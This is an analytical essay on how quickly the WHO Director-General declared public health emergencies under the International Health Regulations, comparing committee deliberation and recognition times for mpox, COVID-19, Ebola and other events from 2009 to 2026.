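At the press conference, Tedros went through the five factors he has to consider and gave his view of each:

- Information from states showed that the virus had spread rapidly to many countries that had not seen it before.
- The outbreak met the three criteria for a PHEIC.
- The committee had not reached a consensus.
- The scientific evidence was insufficient and left many unknowns.
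- The risk to health was moderate globally and high in Europe, with a clear risk of further international spread but a low risk of interference with travel and trade.

The second item departs from the regulations, because Tedros used the definition of a PHEIC where Article 12(4) lists the Annex 2 questionnaire. This probably made no difference to the result, since an unusual disease in 75 countries would pass the questionnaire too. It does show that he asked first whether the outbreak met the definition. The committee members who opposed a declaration gave much of their attention to whether one would help.

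In June the committee had wanted to wait until more was known, but Tedros counted the lack of evidence among his reasons to act. He described a virus spreading "through new modes of transmission, about which we understand too little". This is close to the precautionary approach that the Independent Panel had recommended the year before.

Judging by the coronavirus and monkeypox cases, the WHO's risk rating had little influence on whether Tedros declared an emergency. In January 2020 the WHO rated the global risk from the new coronavirus as high, but Tedros did not declare an emergency until a week later. In July 2022 he declared one for monkeypox even though the WHO rated the global risk as only moderate.

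About 98% of the patients were men who have sex with men, according to Rosamund Lewis, the WHO's technical lead on the disease. Tedros and the opponents of a declaration drew opposite conclusions from this. The opponents thought targeted measures could therefore stop the outbreak without a declaration. Tedros thought the concentration of cases meant the outbreak could still be stopped, and wanted a declaration to mobilize countries while there was time, above all to share vaccines and treatments. Mike Ryan, who led the WHO's emergencies programme, added that Tedros wanted governments to take the outbreak seriously "regardless of who it affects".

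Tedros said that he had to act as a "tie-breaker", and Ryan denied that he was going against the committee. The committee had split nine to six, however, and Tedros acknowledged that the opponents had a simple majority. His description tactfully spared the committee an open rebuff, but it wasn't legally required. When Kai Kupferschmidt, a journalist at *Science*, suggested that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC under the 2005 regulations without the committee recommending it, Ryan agreed.

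### How lawyers and health experts judged the decision

The lawyer Lawrence Gostin, who had also objected to the COVID-19 decision in January 2020, called the majority's position "baffling" and thought it "crystal clear" that the outbreak met every criterion. Another expert said that a declaration was already warranted a month earlier and that the delay had frustrated many colleagues. Both comments appear in EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, a reprint of a ScienceInsider report. Some public health experts praised a "bold decision", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak*.

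There is still a reasonable case against the Director-General's decision to set aside the committee's majority, and it concerns the standing of expert advice more than monkeypox. The committee exists partly so that a declaration rests on more than one official's judgement. Setting aside a majority makes it easier for a government that dislikes a later declaration to dismiss it as a personal or political choice. Experts may also take less care over advice they expect him to ignore.

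These drawbacks are real but were probably small in this instance. Tedros gave the count when a journalist asked for it, and the WHO published both sides' arguments on the day of the declaration, so anyone could check his reasoning against theirs. The regulations also make little sense if he must always follow the majority, because the committee would then be making the decision that Article 49 assigns to him.

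Within three months, the committee agreed with him. PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that on 20 October its members agreed by consensus that the outbreak "continues to meet" the criteria for a PHEIC. This somewhat supports the July decision, but it doesn't prove that the nine opponents had been wrong, because they had new evidence by October and continuing an emergency is an easier step than declaring one. Tedros ended the emergency on 11 May 2023, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*.

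### A new strain in eastern Congo

Four months later, in September 2023, scientists detected clade Ib in South Kivu, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). A common laboratory test for clade I could not identify the strain because it lacks the stretch of DNA that the test detects. Clade Ib seemed to spread mainly through sexual networks, and it added to already growing outbreaks of other strains. The DRC had reported more mpox almost every year for over a decade, with a sharp rise in 2023.

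By mid-August 2024 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths since January, according to PAHO's *WHO Director-General declares mpox outbreak a public health emergency of international concern* (2024). In July 2022 Tedros had declared an emergency over a similar number of cases, about 16,000, but only five deaths. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in severity, because many of the Congolese cases were suspected rather than confirmed, and doctors are more likely to report severe illness where tests are scarce. Even so, about a hundred times as many people had died in the Congolese outbreak, most of them before the WHO convened a committee.

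Spread to neighbouring countries changed this. On 24 July 2024 the WHO learned of two confirmed cases in Rwanda, both in people who had travelled to the DRC, as VaccineNation reported. Burundi declared an outbreak on 25 July, and Kenya and Uganda confirmed cases at around the same time, according to UN Geneva's *Mpox is still being transmitted across the world, says UN health agency* (2024). None of the four countries had reported mpox before. Burundi had 61 of the 68 cases they reported by 7 August.

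Tedros said on Sunday 4 August that he was considering convening an emergency committee (Medical Xpress, *WHO chief mulls calling emergency committee on mpox*, 2024). On Wednesday 7 August he announced that he would convene one "as soon as possible" (ASCP, *WHO To Convene Expert Meeting To Decide If Mpox Outbreak In Africa*, 2024), because the virus had spread outside the DRC and might spread further, within Africa and beyond (UN, *WHO / GLOBAL HEALTH ISSUES*). The committee met a week after the announcement.

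### Africa declares first

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, acted a day before the WHO. On 13 August 2024 its head, Jean Kaseya, declared the agency's first "public health emergency of continental security". The African Union's Executive Council gave the agency the power to do so in July 2022, according to allAfrica's *Mpox Outbreaks in Africa Constitute a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security*.

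Think Global Health reported that Kaseya had consulted health experts and African leaders beforehand. One of those leaders, South African president Cyril Ramaphosa, backed the declaration in a statement (South African Presidency, 2024). He cited 17,541 cases in 13 African countries that year, 2,822 of them confirmed by laboratories, and a 160% increase over the same period of 2023.

The continental declaration has a different purpose from a PHEIC. Kaseya wanted it to let Africa lead and coordinate its own response, and to stop wealthier countries from putting themselves first in the supply of vaccines, as they had during the COVID-19 pandemic. The declaration has no legal effect on the WHO, whose Director-General must still apply the IHR.

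The Africa CDC's public declaration of an mpox emergency can't explain why the WHO committee met, because Tedros had announced the meeting six days before the declaration. But it came before the committee met and may have put pressure on the members, since advice to wait would have looked like a rejection of African governments' judgement. The evidence was strong enough to persuade the committee without that pressure.

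### The declaration of 14 August 2024

This time the group's advice was unanimous, according to its chair, the Nigerian infectious disease specialist Dimie Ogoina, cited in CIDRAP's *WHO declares global public health emergency for mpox surge in Africa*. Tedros accepted it within hours. By then the four neighbouring countries had confirmed more than 100 cases of clade Ib in a month, and the WHO believed the true number was higher because many people with symptoms had not been tested.

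The contrast with 2022 owes more to the outbreak than to new committee members. The 2024 outbreak was killing far more people, and a strain of the more lethal clade had just entered four countries, so the argument that the disease was mild, which had carried weight in July 2022, no longer held. New membership explains little, since nine of the 16 members listed in WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* had also served on the earlier committee, including Ogoina and the 2022 chair, Jean-Marie Okwo-Bele.

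In 2022 Tedros issued temporary recommendations, the WHO's formal advice to governments on how to respond, together with the declaration. In 2024 he issued them on 19 August, five days after declaring the emergency. He ended this second emergency on 5 September 2025.

### How a same-day decision can follow months of waiting

A Director-General can delay the emergency committee's first meeting until the evidence is clear. In 2022 Tedros called the committee while the evidence was still ambiguous, and its members deferred. In 2024 he waited until clade Ib had crossed several borders. That spread settled the question most likely to have divided the committee, so its members had little left to disagree about.

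The WHO was not legally required to wait for the virus to cross a border. South Kivu borders both Rwanda and Burundi, so the risk of international spread existed months before either country reported a case. Tedros could have called a committee in the spring of 2024. It might have advised a declaration then, or split as the 2022 committee had. A split would have lengthened the deliberation, but the declaration might still have come earlier than it did.

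There were legitimate reasons to wait. Mpox had circulated in the DRC for decades, and a rise in a familiar disease is harder to call "extraordinary" than its sudden appearance in dozens of new countries. Poor access to testing also made it hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the new strain. Ogoina, however, gave a more critical explanation for the long delay. He said on the day of the declaration that mpox had been "neglected" in Africa and had later caused the global outbreak of 2022. The 2022 committee had made a similar complaint at its first meeting, when it noted that countries had failed to control the virus in Africa for years and asked for a longer-term effort there.

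### Recognition and deliberation times

The delays depend on the choice of start date, far more so in 2024 than in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date used | 13 May, when the WHO learned of the British household | 24 July, when the WHO learned of the cases in Rwanda |
| First committee meeting | 23 June | 14 August |
| Declaration | 23 July | 14 August |
| Days before the first meeting | 41 | 21 |
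| Deliberation time | 30 days | 0 days |
| Recognition time | 71 days | 21 days |
| Days to declaration from an earlier start | 77, from the traveller's case on 7 May | 319 to 348, from the detection of clade Ib in September 2023 |

The 2022 deliberation time was 30 days, compared with 8 for COVID-19. If Tedros had declared the emergency at the June meeting, he would have cut recognition time by about two fifths.

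For 2022, 13 May is the better start date because the traveller had no connection with the household cluster. The argument for 7 May is that the WHO says it began alerting governments to the outbreak on 11 May, before it knew of the household cluster. The choice changes the total by six days.

For 2024, the 21 days from 24 July show how quickly the WHO reacted once it learned that the virus had left the DRC. But Tedros declared an emergency over the upsurge in the DRC and its neighbours, so this count leaves out most of the event. The longer figure starts in September 2023, when scientists detected the strain, but the WHO may not have been notified until later. It is a range because only the month of detection is known. Recognition time for the whole event was probably much closer to ten months than to three weeks.

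## What happened in May 2026, when the declaration came before the committee?

Tedros declared a PHEIC over an Ebola epidemic in the DRC and Uganda on 17 May 2026, two days before an Emergency Committee met to discuss it. No Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before the committee met. The committee agreed with him on 19 May, and he issued temporary recommendations on 22 May. Recognition time was 12 days, counted from the first alert on 5 May.

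The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. It had caused two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and the DRC in 2012, and had killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients. Doctors had no approved vaccine or specific treatment for it.

### From social media reports to a laboratory result

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | The WHO's office in the DRC finds social media reports of unexplained deaths | 0 |
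| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates in depth | 8 |
| 14 May | Congolese authorities tell the WHO that eight samples contain an Ebola-type virus | 9 |
| 15 May | Sequencing identifies Bundibugyo virus; Uganda confirms its first imported case; both countries declare outbreaks | 10 |
| 16 May | Uganda confirms a second imported case | 11 |
| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC | 12 |
| 19 May | The committee meets and agrees | 14 |
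| 22 May | Tedros issues temporary recommendations | 17 |

The reports came from Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in Ituri province, near the borders with Uganda and South Sudan. Four health workers there had died within four days. WHO noted in its risk assessment of 22 May, *Bundibugyo virus disease, DRC (with exportation to Uganda)* (2026), that the authorities had been slow to verify the signal.

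The first laboratory results were misleading because the standard Ebola kit cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. A laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, used the kit on 20 samples, and all were negative, which ruled out only the common type of Ebola. The samples then had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, which has the country's only laboratory able to identify the virus (Anderson, 2026, *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*). Early symptoms also resemble malaria and typhoid, which are common in the region. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people.

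Uganda's first patient was an elderly man from the DRC who entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. The hospital took a sample on admission, and a Ugandan laboratory confirmed the virus four days later. The second patient had also travelled from the DRC but had no apparent link to the first.

Official documents give different dates for the declaration. The WHO's outbreak notice and PAHO's *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) related to Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026) give 16 May. The formal statement is dated 17 May, and Tedros later told journalists that he had acted "early on Sunday", which was the 17th. He may have made the decision late on Saturday and published it after midnight. This section uses 17 May. Using 16 May would shorten recognition time by only a day.

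### The evidence on the day of the declaration

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the figures Tedros had. Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths across at least three health zones. Kampala had two confirmed cases, one of them fatal. The committee of January 2020 did not advise a declaration even with 557 confirmed cases from China alone, compared with ten in total here.

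Tedros treated the gaps in the data as a reason for concern. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive (eight of 20 in WHO's risk assessment), and clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across Ituri. He inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than the official counts. In January 2020, the committee had a similar mix of alarming signs and missing information, and half its members wanted to wait.

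Tedros had to show that the event was "extraordinary", which Ebola in the DRC is not by itself. This was the country's 17th outbreak, and the previous one had ended only in December 2025, after 64 cases. He relied on the number of suspected cases, the infections among health workers, the conflict and the lack of a vaccine. International spread was easier to show, because the virus had already reached Kampala. Although he moved early in the procedure, he still acted after the virus had crossed a border, as he had with mpox in 2024.

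The WHO rated the risk as high for the region but low for the world. A PHEIC does not require a risk to every country. This was the first declaration after the 2024 amendments took effect, so Tedros also had to decide whether the event was a pandemic emergency, and he decided it was not.

The original statement included a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, in a person returning from Ituri, but further testing was negative and the WHO corrected the statement the same day. The error did not affect the grounds for a declaration, because the two patients in Kampala were enough to show international spread. It illustrates a risk of deciding within two days of the first firm results, when laboratories are still checking them.

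### The legal route through Article 12(2)

Tedros made the declaration under Article 12(2), which applies when the Director-General and the affected states agree about an event. He consulted the health ministers of both countries. In his statement he thanked their governments for "their frankness in assessing the risk", which suggests that neither objected.

This route was possible because the DRC and Uganda both cooperated. Reza Khabook, a doctoral researcher in international law, reads the article as allowing it only with their agreement (*A Lesson Not Learned*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). On that reading, if either state had objected, the usual order of steps would have applied, but the objection would not have blocked the declaration.

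Article 12(4) requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice, and on 17 May there was none. In his statement, Tedros listed the information from the two states, the scientific evidence and the assessment of risk among the things he had considered, but not the committee's advice. Read strictly, Article 12(4) would make the declaration premature, but that reading would leave Article 12(2) with little effect. It makes more sense to read Article 12(4) as requiring the Director-General to consider any advice the committee has given by the time he decides.

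Tedros defended the step at the World Health Assembly on 19 May, citing concern over the "scale and speed" of the epidemic, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. In a longer explanation to journalists the next day, published by WHO (2026), he mentioned almost 600 suspected cases, spread to several urban areas, deaths among health workers, heavy population movement and the lack of vaccines and treatments. He therefore thought it "urgent to act immediately". Some of those figures were newer than the declaration, but the statement of 17 May contains the same concerns.

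Earlier Directors-General could have used this route whenever the affected states agreed, and so could Tedros in 2024. In May 2026 he changed his practice and used it.

### The committee's agreement

The committee met on the evening of 19 May, during the World Health Assembly. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee's advice "aligned with" both of Tedros's decisions, that the event was a PHEIC and that it was not a pandemic emergency. So the members advised on these decisions as well as on recommendations, even though Tedros had used Article 12(2).

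The committee's agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the same advice would have been two days earlier. The chair, Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria, told journalists that "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was a PHEIC. Those two aims conflict. Members who disagreed would have had to contradict a public declaration at the start of a deadly epidemic, which is much harder than advising the Director-General to wait. They also had more evidence than Tedros had used. By 19 May, confirmed cases in Ituri had risen from 8 to 30, and suspected cases had passed 500.

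The WHO issued its temporary recommendations on 22 May, three days after the meeting and five days after the declaration. Governments already had detailed advice, which Tedros had attached to the statement of 17 May. It covered contact tracing, safe burials and screening of departing travellers, among other things, and urged other countries not to close their borders. The recommendations added some useful points, including a warning that the common testing platform could not detect the virus. By that date the WHO had raised its rating of the risk within the DRC from high to very high.

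### Praise and criticism

Khabook praised the declaration for its "swiftness" and "procedural grounding", and thought it reflected the lessons of COVID-19. He instead criticized governments, several of which soon imposed travel bans. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat promotes a plan to develop vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a new threat, and its *Day Zero* (2026) started that count from the declaration. The Africa CDC had declared an emergency a day before the WHO in 2024, but this time it was still consulting its own experts when the WHO made its declaration.

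The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that the WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros answered that Rubio might not understand the regulations, under which the WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. Both had a point, since national authorities have to find and verify outbreaks, but the WHO's own office had seen the first reports on 5 May and the WHO learned of a positive test only nine days later. The United States had left the WHO and withdrawn its funding. When journalists asked whether American cuts to surveillance in the DRC had delayed detection, Tedros would not draw a direct link.

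There is a reasonable case against declaring an emergency before the committee meets, although neither Rubio nor Khabook objected to that order. A committee that meets afterwards is a weaker check on the Director-General's judgement. This probably did no harm in May 2026, because the facts were clear enough. In a more ambiguous event, such as the early mpox outbreak of 2022, a Director-General could declare an emergency that most of the experts would have opposed, and they would then have to either endorse it or embarrass him. A future Director-General under pressure from a powerful state could also misuse the precedent.

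### How much time the reversal saved

Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved little time directly. If Tedros had waited and declared it at the meeting, recognition time would have been 14 days instead of 12. But preparing a committee can take longer. In August 2024, the mpox committee met a week after he announced it. A similar delay in 2026 would have moved the declaration to around 24 May, so declaring first saved between two days and a week.

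Declaring first also removed the risk of a deferral, which had delayed declarations by 8 days in 2020 and 30 days in 2022. That matters more for future events than it did here, because the committee agreed on 19 May and so would probably have advised a declaration if Tedros had asked it first.

Ten of the 12 days passed before laboratories identified the virus, and changing the committee's role would not have shortened that wait. The virus had also been spreading well before the first alert. The earliest patient the WHO had identified was a health worker in Bunia who fell ill or died on 24 April (its documents differ), 23 days before the declaration. In its outbreak notice, the WHO called the time from this patient's first symptoms to laboratory confirmation a "four-week detection gap", though the dates it gave are only 19 days apart. Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous pathogens,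 said on 20 May that the outbreak had probably started even earlier, "a couple of months ago".

The last two days also went quickly because of conditions that will not always hold. Ebola is a known danger, so nobody had to establish that it was severe or spread between people, as the WHO had to with the new coronavirus. Once the laboratory in Kinshasa had identified the virus, Tedros knew roughly how deadly it was and that no vaccine existed. Both governments announced their outbreaks on the day of that result. An unfamiliar disease or a reluctant government would have made it harder for him to decide so quickly, with or without a committee.

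### The epidemic up to November 2026

The DRC had 105 confirmed cases by 24 May, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). On 6 June the WHO counted 534 confirmed cases across the DRC and Uganda, including 93 deaths. Part of this increase came from wider testing, which found people who were already ill.

The committee met again on 18 August. The WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that, on the committee's advice, Tedros kept the PHEIC in place and again found that the event was not a pandemic emergency. By then the WHO listed community transmission only in the DRC.

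Tedros opened the third meeting on 17 November by reporting much worse figures, with more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in 67 health zones across eight provinces. Cases had more than doubled in three months, as RTTNews' *Ebola Cases More Than Double In 3 Months In DR Congo* (2026) reported. Kenya had nine cases linked to an imported one, and Nigeria had one imported case.

These numbers strongly support Tedros's judgement in May that the outbreak was extraordinary and larger than it looked. They also show that a fast declaration guarantees little. By November, rapid transmission had stopped in most of the early centres of the epidemic, and more than two dozen laboratories could test for the virus, up from two. Yet 400 to 500 new cases were still appearing each week, and two thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were finding patients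 too late. After the meeting, WHO (2026) issued updated recommendations that called for better security and faster research.

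## How long have these decisions taken across all events since 2009?

In the eight emergencies for which a committee met before the declaration, the median deliberation time was 4.5 days. The mean was 40 days, mostly because Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Kivu region of the DRC 273 days after the committee first met. Recognition time was usually much longer than deliberation time, with a median of about 45 days, because most of the waiting came before any committee had met.

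### The twelve events

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) counted nine events that Directors-General had put to a committee since the regulations took effect in 2007. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, an analysis of 101 committee statements, lists the same eight events before COVID-19. The two mpox outbreaks and the 2026 Ebola epidemic bring the total to twelve, of which nine became PHEICs.

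The table counts a two-day session as one meeting. It gives the meetings held up to the declaration for the nine PHEICs, and all meetings for the other three events.

| Event | First alert | First meeting | Meetings before the decision | Declaration | Recognition time (days) | Deliberation time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 21 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 1 | 25 April 2009 | 4 | 0 |
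| Polio | No single alert | 28 April 2014 | 1 | 5 May 2014 | – | 7 |
| West African Ebola | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 1 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 2 |
| Zika | About 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 | 1 February 2016 | About 60 | 0 |
| Kivu Ebola | By mid-August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 4 | 17 July 2019 | Over 330 | 273 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 2 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 8 |
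| Mpox 2022 | 13 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 2 | 23 July 2022 | 71 | 30 |
| Mpox 2024 | 24 July 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 1 | 14 August 2024 | 21 | 0 |
| Ebola 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | – |
| MERS | 22 September 2012 | 9 July 2013 | 10 | Never | – | – |
| Yellow fever | Early 2016 | About four months after the alert | 2 | Never | – | – |
| Équateur Ebola | 2018 | 2018 | 1 | Never | – | – |

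### The dates before COVID-19

The first PHEIC was for a new strain of H1N1 influenza (swine flu). WHO's *Swine influenza situation in USA and Mexico* (2009) dates the first official reports of human cases to 21 April 2009. Four days later, the committee held its first meeting and then Director-General Margaret Chan followed its advice and declared an emergency, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. The delay would be considerably longer than four days if counted from an earlier informal alert, since Mullen and colleagues put the first meeting about a month after the first cases were detected.

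Polio has no usable start date because the disease was old and the problem was a worsening trend. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *WHO convenes International Health Regulations Emergency Committee on polio* listed ten countries with active transmission in April 2014, seven of which had been reinfected after being free of the virus. The virus had also kept crossing borders between January and April, usually the low season. The committee met on 28 and 29 April, and Chan declared the emergency on 5 May, according to *International spread of wild poliovirus WHO Statement*, a summary by Ireland's disease surveillance centre. The seven days from 28 April to 5 May do not reflect a deferral, because the committee found that all the conditions for a PHEIC were met and six of those days passed after the meeting had ended.

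For West African Ebola, the count starts on 23 March 2014, when the WHO published the official notification. The committee first met on 6 and 7 August, after Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*. The committee's meeting took up two of the 138 days between notification and declaration. The count leaves out the earlier months of the outbreak, which began in December 2013.

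The start of the Zika event is harder to date, because the committee was concerned less about infection with the mosquito-borne virus than about an apparent link to neurological disorders and malformations in newborn babies. The appropriate start is therefore the alert on neurological disorders that the WHO and its regional office for the Americas issued about two months before the committee first met. Counting from the virus's arrival in the region would give a longer figure. According to WHO, Chan declared the emergency on 1 February 2016, the day of that meeting.

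The Kivu outbreak is the only one in which a committee deferred three times. It did so in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, then advised a declaration on 17 July 2019. Mullen and colleagues put that date more than 11 months after the outbreak began, a recognition time of over 330 days.

### How long committees deliberated

The eight deliberation times, from shortest to longest, are 0, 0, 0, 2, 7, 8, 30 and 273 days. Kivu's 273 days make up 85% of the 320-day total.

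| Group | Events | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events in which a committee met first | 8 | 4.5 | 40 | 0–273 |
| The same events without Kivu | 7 | 2 | 6.7 | 0–30 |
| Events with no deferral | 5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0–7 |
| Events with at least one deferral | 3 | 30 | 103.7 | 8–273 |

The mean of 40 days describes none of the eight decisions well. Seven took less time than that, and the eighth took almost seven times as long. The median is better, but it is the midpoint between two quite different times, 2 days for West African Ebola and 7 days for polio.

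Separating the events by whether the committee deferred is more informative. When members advised a declaration at their first meeting, the Director-General declared an emergency within a week, and in three of those five events on the same day. When members did not, the delay ranged from just over a week to nine months. Anyone using these figures to plan for a future emergency therefore needs to estimate both the chance of a deferral and its length.

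These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only eight events. Committees deferred in three of the eight, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%. The interval for the median deliberation time is 0 to 30 days, at about 93% confidence. The median deferral of 30 days is the figure for a single event, mpox in 2022, and the longest of the three deferrals was 34 times the shortest.

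These intervals are probably too narrow, because calculating them assumes that the events are independent and that the process stayed the same. The same people made several of the decisions. Chan made the first four declarations, each after a single meeting, while all three deferred events occurred under Tedros. This difference may have more to do with the outbreaks than with the two Directors-General, since Chan also convened the MERS committee, which met ten times without advising a declaration.

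### The events that never became emergencies

A committee may be right not to declare an emergency, and then there is no delay to measure. This makes cases like MERS, or Middle East respiratory syndrome, difficult to assess. The WHO first learned of the coronavirus that causes MERS in September 2012. Chan convened the committee 290 days later, on 9 July 2013. Members wanted more information, so they met again on 17 July and concluded, according to the WHO, that the conditions for a PHEIC were not met. They reached the same conclusion at every later meeting.

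The MERS committee held its tenth and last meeting on 2 September 2015, 785 days after its first. (WHO's *MERS-CoV IHR Emergency Committee* gives July 2015 as the end of the series, but Mullen and colleagues and ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, both give the September date.) According to ECDC's *IHR Emergency Committee alerts to continued and significant public health risks*, members had a "heightened sense of concern" but still didn't consider the situation an emergency. South Korea had just had the largest outbreak outside the Middle East, with 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths.

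MERS did not go on to become a pandemic, which would have made those 785 days look like the worst delay in the record. By May 2020 the disease had reached more than 24 countries and killed 876 people, but most infections happened in hospitals and the virus did not spread continuously among the general public. That only partly supports the committee's judgement, because the test in Article 1 is the risk of spread, and a risk can be real even if the spread never happens.

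The other two refusals are also open to debate. In 2018, the committee on Ebola in Équateur, a province in the north-west of the DRC, met once and thought a rapid response could control the outbreak, which did end without a declaration. The 2016 decision on yellow fever, about an epidemic that began in Angola, is harder to defend. Mullen and colleagues point out that the committee advised against a PHEIC even though it acknowledged a risk to other states and a need for more international support, which are close to two of the three parts of the definition. Its advice is consistent with the regulations only if the members thought the epidemic was not extraordinary.

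Adding these three refusals to the eight deliberation times as waits that never ended would raise the median from 4.5 to 8 days, which is still close to a week. The mean would become infinite. This assumption is extreme because it treats every refusal as a mistake.

Committees have usually given a first answer quickly, even when that answer was no. The MERS committee took eight days to reach its first conclusion, and the committees on COVID-19, mpox and Kivu Ebola each gave a first answer at their first meeting. Deliberation times for the latter three events are long because that first answer was no, and the declaration came only after the outbreak had grown or spread to new places. By then the COVID-19 and Kivu committees had changed their advice, but most members of the mpox committee still opposed a declaration when the Director-General made one in July 2022. Deliberation time in these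 events was therefore mostly the time it took for the evidence to satisfy the committee or the Director-General, and members spent only a small part of it in discussion.

### Waiting before the first meeting

The Director-General decides when to convene a committee, and that choice can move almost any amount of waiting out of deliberation time. Seven events have both a dated alert and a committee meeting on or before the day of the declaration. The waits before their first meetings were:

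- 4 days for H1N1;
- 21 days for mpox in 2024;
- 22 days for COVID-19;
- 41 days for mpox in 2022;
- about 60 days for Zika;
- at least 61 days for Kivu Ebola;
- 136 days for West African Ebola.

The median is 41 days, compared with a median deliberation time of 2 days for the same seven events. The Kivu outbreak was the only event in which the committee's deliberations lasted longer than the wait for its first meeting.

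Little of this time goes to organizing the meeting. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* notes that the first H1N1 meeting took place by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. The 2024 mpox committee met a week after Tedros announced it. If assembling the experts takes two days to a week, then most of a 41-day wait passes while the WHO learns about the outbreak and the Director-General decides whether it is serious enough for a committee.

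Deliberation time depends heavily on when the committee first meets, so an earlier meeting can make the committee look far slower even if the declaration comes no later. Suppose Chan had convened the committee on West African Ebola on 1 April 2014, and its members had deferred until August. She would still have declared the emergency 138 days after the notification, and the outbreak might have followed the same course, but deliberation would have taken 129 days instead of 2. Across the eight events, the median would rise from 4.5 to 7.5 days and the mean from 40 to 56.

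With mpox in 2024, by contrast, Tedros waited for clear evidence before he convened the committee, and deliberation time was zero. A short deliberation time is therefore weak evidence of a fast system unless recognition time is also short, as it was for H1N1.

No committee met over the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 or the 2026 cluster of hantavirus, a type of virus that people usually catch from rodents. These events are not in the table, however long the WHO watched them, because they had no first meeting or declaration. If one of them had worsened and the Director-General had then convened a committee that immediately supported a declaration, its deliberation time would have been recorded as zero.

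Many outbreaks never reach a committee. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, a study of how quickly people discovered and reported outbreaks, found 73 WHO notices of new outbreaks from 2010 to 2014 that met its criteria. In the same five years, Chan convened committees for three events: MERS, polio and West African Ebola. Most of the 73 were surely local problems that did not need a committee, and 93 of the 347 outbreaks in the full study were cholera. Even so, the Director-General decides not to convene a committee far more often than a committee says no, and those decisions are much less visible. A committee has to write a report after each meeting, but the regulations do not require the Director-General to explain why no committee met.

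### What published studies have measured

Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, compared the H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika emergencies. They divided the time from the start of each outbreak to the declaration into the period before health authorities detected the outbreak, which they attributed to weak surveillance, and the period from detection to declaration, which they called mobilization. Slow mobilization caused almost twice as much delay as weak surveillance, according to York University's news release on the study, *York U research explains why global responses to pandemics are too slow* (2018), so nearly two thirds of the delay came after detection.

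This matches the pattern in the table, where long waits followed the first alert. Like the mean deliberation time, it probably depends heavily on one event. In the table, West African Ebola took 138 days to reach a declaration, compared with 4 for H1N1 and about 60 for Zika.

The researchers also considered seven hypotheses about what makes the response faster. The two obvious ones, severity and the number of affected countries, didn't explain the speed. According to York University, H1N1 was the least severe of the three but drew the fastest response. It had also reached only three countries when Chan declared the emergency, compared with 21 for Zika (Mullen and colleagues give 25). Responses seemed to be faster when the disease was new, when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays, and when it had infected US citizens.

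Hoffman suggested that direct effects on Americans might even be a necessary condition, since each declaration came within days of the first American infections. Three events are too few to establish this, and at least one has a simpler explanation. The United States was one of the first two countries to report H1N1, so American infections were part of how the world discovered the virus. An infected American is also often a sign that a disease has crossed an ocean, which is relevant under Article 1 whatever the patient's nationality. The 2024 mpox declaration is evidence that effects on Americans are not necessary, because Tedros made it over spread between the DRC and its neighbours.

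In its news release, York University blamed the slow response on "political dilly-dallying". The measurement doesn't justify that, because the time between detection and declaration includes laboratory work, field investigations and the difficulty of judging an unfamiliar disease, as well as any political reluctance. Hoffman and Silverberg accept that some delay is necessary, and they offered their hypotheses for other researchers to test.

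The main finding may not hold for the most recent emergency. The 2026 Ebola declaration came 12 days after the first alert, but the virus may have been spreading for about two months by then. If so, detecting the outbreak took several times as long as getting from the first alert to the declaration.

### Whether the process has become faster

Recognition time appears to have fallen. The median was about 100 days for the four emergencies before COVID-19 that have a usable start date, and about 25 days for COVID-19 and the three emergencies since. The three Ebola emergencies, which involved related viruses, took 138 days, over 330 days and 12 days to recognize.

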